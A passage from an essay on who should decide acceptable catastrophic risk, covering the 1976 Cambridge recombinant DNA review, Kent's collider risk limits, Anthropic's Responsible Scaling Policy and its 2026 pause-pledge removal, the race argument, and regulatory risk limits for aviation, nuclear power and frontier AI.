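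At a second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, which was later extended until February 1977. Radical scientists in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had drawn up the list of speakers on both sides. They also pointed out that work at lower levels continued, although many scientists thought it just as dangerous.

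The council also asked for a review board. In a City of Cambridge letter of 6 August 1976, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had chosen residents "from different walks of life". He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, and few of them would come without a settled view. He also mentioned the problem of researchers controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

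The board included a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a former councillor and a public health nurse. None of the members did research in biology, but one was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and the city's health commissioner also sat on the board. Reports of its size differ. Science for the People and the Crimson counted nine appointees, the Crimson's account of the verdict describes eight members, and Cambridge Day says seven.

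Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He did not ask it to weigh the benefits to medicine or to judge whether people ought to move genes between species. The board could hire consultants and request reports from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which also had P3 laboratories. The members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

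They decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, with some additions. On 7 February 1977 the council voted nine to none to make this law, as the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977). Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour.

Laboratories had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in researchers' guts. P3 experiments had to use a weakened host that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The ordinance banned any experiment the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3. A new city committee would check every proposal, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

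Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, were both impressed by the board. Wald praised its "sober judgement", and Meselson's one reservation was that the rules for P3 work would have been strict enough for P4. The respect of both men is better evidence that the process was sound than the verdict is, because the board might simply have sided with the better speakers. The scientists in favour had the more polished case, according to Cambridge Day, and the universities had campaigned hard for months with street stalls and laboratory tours.

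Other academics disliked the idea of citizens having a say over research. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a 1977 essay, describes the widespread belief that people outside a field should not constrain its inquiries, and warns that letting citizens in would set a precedent. Eight other cities and two states did follow with their own laws, but there is less evidence of the predicted damage to research. Around 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's committee and so has some stake in its reputation, says clear rules helped attract them. Nobody has traced a public health crisis to the technology.

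The board still missed the danger of deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored threats such as bioterrorism. Sullivan's question did not exclude that danger, but the scientists had framed the subject as one of containment, and the citizens largely adopted that framing.

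### How small a chance would be small enough?

Neither Compton's colleagues nor the Cambridge board worked out what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Kent tried to do so after a scare in 1999, when some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also cited the evidence that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

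Arguments of this type give an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate, and the true risk may be zero. One group's main bound was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which the group called safe. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He asked whether we would still go ahead if the bound were the actual risk. No government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so he concluded that the bound alone cannot justify running it.

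The same group said its figures made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But its bound was two in 100 million for each ten-year period, and over 50 million such periods that would allow the Earth's destruction to be more likely than not. The other group, whose report the laboratory used to reassure the public, at first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". By Kent's method, that bound amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the group withdrew the remark and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knows, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval on the basis of the revised report.

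Kent derived his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste, under which a yearly chance of killing roughly five people is unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million. Six billion deaths are about a billion times worse, so the chance should be about a billion times smaller, or one in 10^15 a year. The limit is stricter if future generations count. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the limit falls to one in 10^22 a year.

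Compton's figure of three in a million is three billion times higher than the looser of these limits. Hubinger's estimate for AI, spread evenly at about 1 percent a year, is ten trillion times higher than the same limit.

Kent's limits require more certainty than any calculation can give. If there is even one chance in a million that the physicists' reasoning contains a mistake, their argument cannot by itself establish a risk as low as one in 10^15. Taken literally, the limits might forbid almost any experiment in new territory. Kent answers that researchers could often lower their bounds on the risk a great deal with more theory and cautious preliminary experiments, and that we should try this before declaring it impossible.

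Kent also concedes that he left out the benefits, which is a serious omission if they could be large. A collider offers knowledge and a small chance of some unforeseen invention. Defenders of advanced AI can point to Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, in which longer lives justify risks of many percent. But Kent observes that a benefit can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the physicists had told the public that their risk was negligible.

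Some officials at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had considered comparing the risk with that of an asteroid strike, which is around one in a billion a year. On this view, a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than one we already live with. Kent finds this unpersuasive, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. His objection applies to a developer who says that the world is dangerous anyway, but not to one who claims to reduce the total risk.

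Kent is firmer about who should set the limit than about what the number should be. He argues that an institution should not leave the decision to scientists it has picked to assess its own experiments. He wants limits agreed well before anyone needs them, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the outcome, and he thinks policy should rest on the majority's view of how bad extinction would be. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, made a related point in 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water. According to Wellerstein, he wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for taking "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He most feared that the public would find out how casually the experts had reasoned and turn against science altogether.

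### Why Cambridge could refuse

Trinity is a poor precedent for AI developers, although it is the most dramatic case of scientists risking everyone's lives. The scientists who studied the feared catastrophe assumed the worst at each step and still concluded that it could not happen. By contrast, an AI leader who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent or more believes the danger is real and goes on anyway. Compton's colleagues could have argued that no reasonable person would object to a risk so close to zero. That argument might satisfy the test of reasons each person could accept, though no outsider could have checked the physics.

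The secrecy had some justification, because a public hearing on whether the bomb would burn the atmosphere would have revealed the bomb to Germany and Japan. But if the scientists did not tell the president about the risk, secrecy does not explain why. Frontier AI developers cannot cite secrecy as a reason for not asking the public, because their leaders discuss the odds of catastrophe on podcasts. They can still argue, as Compton could, that a rival may get there first. Cambridge's biologists had rivals too, since other universities were starting the same work, but falling a few months behind them would have meant losing a prize rather than a war.

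Delay also did little harm in Cambridge. Harvard's new laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, so only MIT was losing time by the end. The council might have been less patient if thousands of local jobs had already depended on the research. AI companies have made far larger commitments than Harvard's biologists had, and the longer a society waits to ask whether to accept the risk, the more it loses by refusing.

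The council had the power to refuse the research, and its members were accountable to voters. It halted the research for seven months, kept a permanent ban on the most hazardous experiments, and gave an official the right to close a laboratory. This was far better authorization than anything at Trinity, but it was incomplete, because a microbe that escaped from Harvard could have spread across the river to Boston, whose residents had no vote.

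Cambridge could protect its residents from accidents in local laboratories by refusing to allow recombinant DNA research, even if biologists continued it elsewhere. A city that turned away a frontier AI developer would leave its residents in nearly as much danger, because the company could train the same model somewhere else.

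## Anthropic's pause pledge and its removal in 2026

Since no city can stop a frontier AI developer the way Cambridge stopped Harvard, a lot depends on whether developers will stop themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to do so under certain conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it removed the promise in February 2026. The policy was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

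### The promise and its exceptions

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Each level had its own precautions. The company's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

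Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It would test a model after each fourfold increase in effective computing power, using tests designed to give warning before the model became dangerous. If a test gave warning and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, or until the warning proved false. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

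Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk does "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government proposal, described the pledge as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic's 2023 announcement was a little weaker, stating that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

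Anthropic widened the exception for rivals in the second version of its policy, of October 2024, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the wording. If a rival passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent precautions, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This exception, set out in a footnote, relied on the marginal-risk defence that Anthropic had rejected in a footnote in 2023. The main text still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels", and attached no probability to "acceptable".

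### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company keeps the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, but it promises to delay development only in certain situations, all involving a "highly capable" model. That term at first meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

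| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
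| A rival is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the cases that the other two leave out. It is also the most likely to apply, since Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic separately promises to make a "significant effort" to match better safeguards that a rival has introduced and that it could copy at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

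The standard for going ahead changed too. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A large benefit can now justify a risk that would have been unacceptable under the old wording. The company has therefore taken on the kind of calculation that Jones and Bostrom attempted, which includes the value of everyone's lives.

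### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on each Risk Report and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, hear about the decision afterwards. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

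An extra check makes sense here because the marginal argument is the easiest for a company to misuse. But the officer also interprets the policy, and so would presumably judge whether the role was major. The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust, and it approved the removal of a pledge it could have enforced. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, though Anthropic has since given the Trust more to do.

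By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. According to its log of changes, Anthropic (2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company already has that freedom, but the new text goes slightly further. In it, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make models safer even in cases the policy doesn't cover, and this wording remains in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

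Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic has to show the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, as it had promised. A model now counts as "highly capable" if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic says it would not count the pace as doubled if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. In that case the promises to delay might never take effect, however much of the research AI was doing.

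### Anthropic's explanation and its critics

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argues that the old scheme had partly worked. Having to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, yet the tests are too weak to show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

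Anthropic adds that the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might find the highest safety levels impossible to meet. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to pause alone, perhaps indefinitely, on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else. It could have avoided this by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

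Williams and Freund report that the company also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The log contains a possible case. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a more advanced one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The timing fits the company's account that the thresholds had become unworkable, but it fits equally well with the suspicion that the company weakened the rules once they began to constrain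 it.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new version because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still regret that Anthropic gave up a way to signal the danger. They think a company that stopped at great cost to itself would have convinced many people that the danger was real, but that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying going ahead will not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as the excuse. Finally, they object that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", since its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions.

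They came to support the change, on balance, because they value the openness of the Risk Reports and of a new public list of safety goals, and because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old pledge mainly gave the public false comfort. But anyone who defends the new policy this way concedes a good deal to the company's critics, because Anthropic had let people believe for more than two years that it would stop, and Williams and Freund note that it did not correct them.

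### The race argument

Anthropic's main justification is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Version 3.0 argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, along with much of its influence.

The argument has force because even someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe could accept it, and the more she feared careless developers, the stronger it would seem to her. Resigning in protest or closing the company would feel morally cleaner, but on this view it would leave the work to people who worry less about the danger.

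A hypothetical example shows the argument's assumptions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company leads and 30 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company stays in the race, it has an even chance of leading, so the total risk is 20 percent. If it drops out, a careless company leads and the risk is 30 percent.

Suppose instead that the careful company's halt had a 40 percent chance of persuading the others to halt too, and that the risk would then be 5 percent. Stopping would carry the same 20 percent risk as staying. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so nobody has observed how rivals would respond. There is some evidence that they follow good examples. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and OpenAI has,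 by Altman's account, paused training its most powerful models. But publishing a framework is easy, and one company's short pause is weak evidence that every serious competitor, including those in China, would accept a long one. On the evidence so far, a lone halt would probably not have stopped the race, though it could have slowed it.

**The company is safer.** There is some evidence for this claim. Anthropic published the first framework, and Williams and Freund confirm that it hasn't lowered the safeguards it already had. But the founders of several AI companies have believed the same about their own companies, and each company was its own judge. Anthropic's presence also reduces the risk only if it is safer than its rivals, yet it uses the argument to justify giving up some of the promises that set it apart. If the careful company in the example came under pressure and cut corners until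 its own risk was 28 percent, staying would remove only one percentage point.

The argument for staying in the race assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't speed it up. If the extra competitor made everyone hurry, and this raised the risk by ten percentage points whoever led, the advantage of staying would vanish. Musk has admitted that his own attempt at a safer company, OpenAI, accelerated AI. Defenders of Anthropic can correctly answer that the other companies have ample money and ambition of their own, which makes any one company's effect hard to measure. When marginal risk matters to a decision, the policy requires the Risk Report to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', but not to estimate how much Anthropic's own releases speed up those competitors. Anthropic defines the analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but if rivals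 are partly responding to Anthropic, some of that risk is avoidable.

Smaller doubts can add up. If there is a 20 percent chance that the others would follow a halt, stopping carries a 25 percent risk. If the company's presence adds five points to the risk, staying carries the same risk. Someone who finds each premise fairly plausible may therefore have no reason to prefer staying.

### When the boldest company decides

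The unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, bears directly on this argument. Suppose that five companies could each take a dangerous step, such as letting an AI system design its successor without supervision, and that each independently has a 20 percent chance of judging the step acceptable. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead and creates a risk that the others' caution cannot offset.

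| Rule | Chance that the step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one company may take it | 67% |
| A majority must agree | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% |

The five judgements are the same in each row, so the result depends mostly on the rule for combining them. Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault, because the most timid company then decides for everyone, even when the step would have been worth taking. Real companies look at much of the same evidence, so their judgements are not independent and the 67 percent figure is too high. It would fall to 20 percent if they always agreed.

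A company that is alone in thinking a step is safe ought to take the others' disagreement as a warning that it may be wrong. For example, if a step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of five companies judges correctly four times in five, one company's verdict that the step is safe makes the odds four to one in favour of safety. If the other four have independently concluded that it is dangerous, the odds become 64 to one against. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that members of such a group hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by deliberating together or deferring to the group.

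Different attitudes to risk produce the same pattern even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose all five companies agree that a step carries a 20 percent risk, and the highest risk each leader would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 30 percent. The average leader would accept 15 percent and hold back, but the boldest of the five would on average accept 25 percent, and his limit determines whether the step is taken. If he learns that his four rivals are more cautious than he is, he learns nothing about the odds, so being alone doesn't suggest that he has made an error. Sharing evidence therefore can't solve this part of the problem, which requires a rule that binds all five.

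Defenders of the race argument may accept all of this and say it proves their point, because the others gain nothing by holding back if the boldest company will take the step anyway. But a company that follows for this reason has adopted the boldest company's standard. If everyone in the example follows whenever one goes ahead, the step is no likelier than before, but an average of 3.4 companies take it instead of one, and each has a dangerous system of its own to control. The result could be worse, because a company may follow a rival that it only imagines. Anthropic's policy releases it from its promise to delay if it lacks clear evidence about competitors. Five companies with that rule could all go ahead even though none of them would have gone first.

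### What follows if the argument is sound

If every premise holds, the company should stay in the race rather than drop out alone. In the worked example, staying in lowers the risk from 30 percent to 20, and a halt by everyone would lower it to 5. A company that continues because this lowers the risk by 10 percentage points also has reason to work for a joint halt, which would lower it by another 15, if it has any real chance of bringing one about. The argument therefore supports proceeding only if the company also works for a joint halt.

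The argument also justifies only staying close enough to the leaders to have influence, not pushing the frontier forward. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead is consistent with this, since no careless rival would be about to overtake it.

Anthropic accepts some of the duty to seek a joint solution. Whenever it relies on marginal risk, it must describe in its Risk Report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down together. Williams and Freund judged in March that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. The policy still lacks a promise to halt if named rivals halt too, with inspectors to check compliance. The race argument is no objection to such a promise, because a company would have to keep it only when its rivals had stopped. Inspection might be difficult,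 and a company might fear that a developer outside the agreement would catch up, but those are reasons to write the conditions carefully.

A good reason to proceed doesn't give someone the right to decide for others. Suppose five builders each want to dam the river above a town. The most careful one reasons that if he declines, a worse builder will take the contract. He may be right, and the town may be safer with his dam than with the alternative. He still needs the town's permission, and asking for it matters because the town can refuse all five builders, which he can't do.

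Anthropic's strongest reply is that it needs no permission if its presence lowers the risk to everyone, since nobody can complain of being made safer. If this were known to be true, much of the complaint about imposing risk would fall away. But the claim rests on contested estimates of how rivals would behave, and Anthropic stands to gain billions if they are accepted. People who must live with the result can reasonably ask that someone else check the estimates. Necessity sometimes excuses acting without permission, as when a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. But the hiker can't reach the owner, whereas Anthropic has been able to put its case to the public and to governments since 2023, and to its credit it has partly done so.

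Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which arguments for continuing "are adequate". Until such a body exists, Anthropic's executives judge whether the company's argument is good enough. Their decision needs the agreement of its board and Trust only when the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

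## Laws that let the developer set the acceptable level of risk

Older dangerous industries already have the kind of outside judge that Anthropic's policy describes as the best arrangement. Public regulators, not the companies, decide how often aircraft may fail and how likely a British reactor may be to kill people living nearby. The companies have to show that they meet those limits.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

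The US limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure based on the accident record. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail disastrously and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion. Häggström's imagined developer accepts a 2 percent risk for each new model without dividing a total in this way.

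British nuclear regulators set an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance that a plant kills any given member of the public, and a lower limit of one in a million, below which they consider the risk "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a plant has 1,000 neighbours, each with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of being killed by it. Over 40 years that amounts to 0.4 expected deaths, and a filter that halved the risk would prevent 0.2 of them. The operator would have to install the filter even if it cost somewhat more than that benefit seemed to be worth, but not if it cost far more. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call this rule vague and blame it for excessive caution.

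The public had no direct say in the aviation figure, which engineers and officials derived from statistics. The public had more influence on the British limits, which came from a long public inquiry in the 1980s into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. Its leader, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could debate them. The regulator did so in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on the safety goals it adopted in 1983, and compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, its main competitor.

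Consultation is much weaker than consent, since a resident who objected still had to live near the reactor. But officials who answered to an elected government heard her objection, and the company that stood to profit did not make the final decision.

These industries have not settled on one acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have set them by weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they measured benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific breakthrough may earn its maker very little.

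Some regulators also tighten their limits faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is one in ten million, which is a hundred times lower. Nobody designed this rule for human extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 6 × 10^22 a year. That is slightly stricter than Kent's lower limit for physics experiments, which he reached by a different method.

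### What the AI rules require

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them enough. The promise doesn't specify who decides this, and in practice the company does. It may define its thresholds by what a model can do, without stating a probability of harm. Governments at the summit declared that they also intended to identify thresholds, but the companies' promise was voluntary and gave no public body the power to reject a company's thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that made the promise and had not published a framework.

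The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of these companies.

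Under the official wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". For each main risk, they define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They explain how they will use the tiers, add a safety margin for errors in their tests, and apply the criteria to their model. They may go ahead if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model.

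The company therefore defines the criteria, applies them and reports the result. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption. Before releasing a model, the company must also send the office a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

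A company can meet these requirements without asking anyone else how much risk to accept. It must describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed, but it can comply by writing that none does. The Code recommends surveys and community consultations to learn how models affect people, not how much danger they would accept. A company may also describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a number. Two companies with identical models could both follow the Code while one accepted ten times as much risk as the other.

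The AI Act gives the Commission more power than the Code suggests. Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company that fails to comply. A public body in Europe can therefore overrule a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. But the Commission has published no limit of its own on acceptable risk, developers don't need its approval before release, and it can step in only if its staff notice the problem. When the Commission published the Code, the lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development.

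California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state cannot punish a company for setting its risk limit too high.

Laws that let developers set the acceptable level of risk give them a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises that its model will have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, and another promises only to keep the risk "acceptable". If both models turn out to be dangerous, the state has a much clearer case against the first company, even though the second promised less.

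New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have ruled that a company's chosen level of risk was unreasonable, even if the company had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The penalties she announced were for failing to submit reports and making false statements, not for accepting too much risk.

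### What the companies chose

These rules largely let developers choose the acceptable level of risk, and the companies' frameworks show how they have done so. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0 percent means that a framework leaves the matter out, and 100 percent means that it handles the matter as well as possible. The median overall score was 18 percent. No company scored above 22 percent on setting a risk tolerance, which covers how clearly it states the maximum risk it will accept and how it arrived at that level. One criterion in this category was whether the company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators.

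| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
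| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's score of 10 percent for consultation is generous, since the company received it for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

The companies that scored best on risk tolerance described the harms they wanted to avoid in some detail, but did not say how likely a harm could be before they would stop. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI described the harm as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither framework specifies whether the company would accept a one-in-ten chance of such an event or only a one-in-a-billion chance. Altman was more specific than OpenAI's framework when he told Fortune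 that even a 6 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

A company that sets its own limits can also remove them. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published the following month, left them out. xAI may have dropped them for reasons unrelated to Grok 4's results, but a threshold set by a regulator would still have been in force when the model exceeded it.

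Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks promise, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly, and one that ignored its own promises could score well. They scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its pause pledge. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. The finding on consultation is the least open to dispute, because the frameworks contained almost nothing about it.

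Competition can also lead companies to accept more risk without openly changing their standards. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a clause allowing it to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors did. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can keep rising unnoticed when developers measure it against a changing baseline. Suppose the riskiest model available carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each company allows itself to add at most one percentage point to the existing risk. After nine releases that each add the full point, the chance is 10 percent, though every company has kept to its limit. Some European transport rules also compare a new system with existing ones, but they prevent this gradual rise by requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall.

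### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set limits on risk, and they also see practical advantages in such limits. A limit that someone else sets in advance keeps a company from finishing a model and then deciding that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. If regulators measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they can hold the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the same standard. Developers would still choose their own safeguards, so they could switch to better ones without waiting for the law to change.

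Setting a limit also means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues expect that societies will find it very hard to agree on these questions. But they point out that companies already answer them implicitly whenever they release a model, and that the difficulty of the public debate is a reason to start it early.

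People who would let developers decide for now can reply that nobody can estimate the risks well enough for a numerical limit to be useful. Aviation regulators had data from millions of flight-hours, while AI developers have few past incidents and poor theories of why their models fail. Regulators also know less than companies about what the models can do and how people use them. A fixed limit might be worse than none, because a company could produce an estimate just below it and claim official approval.

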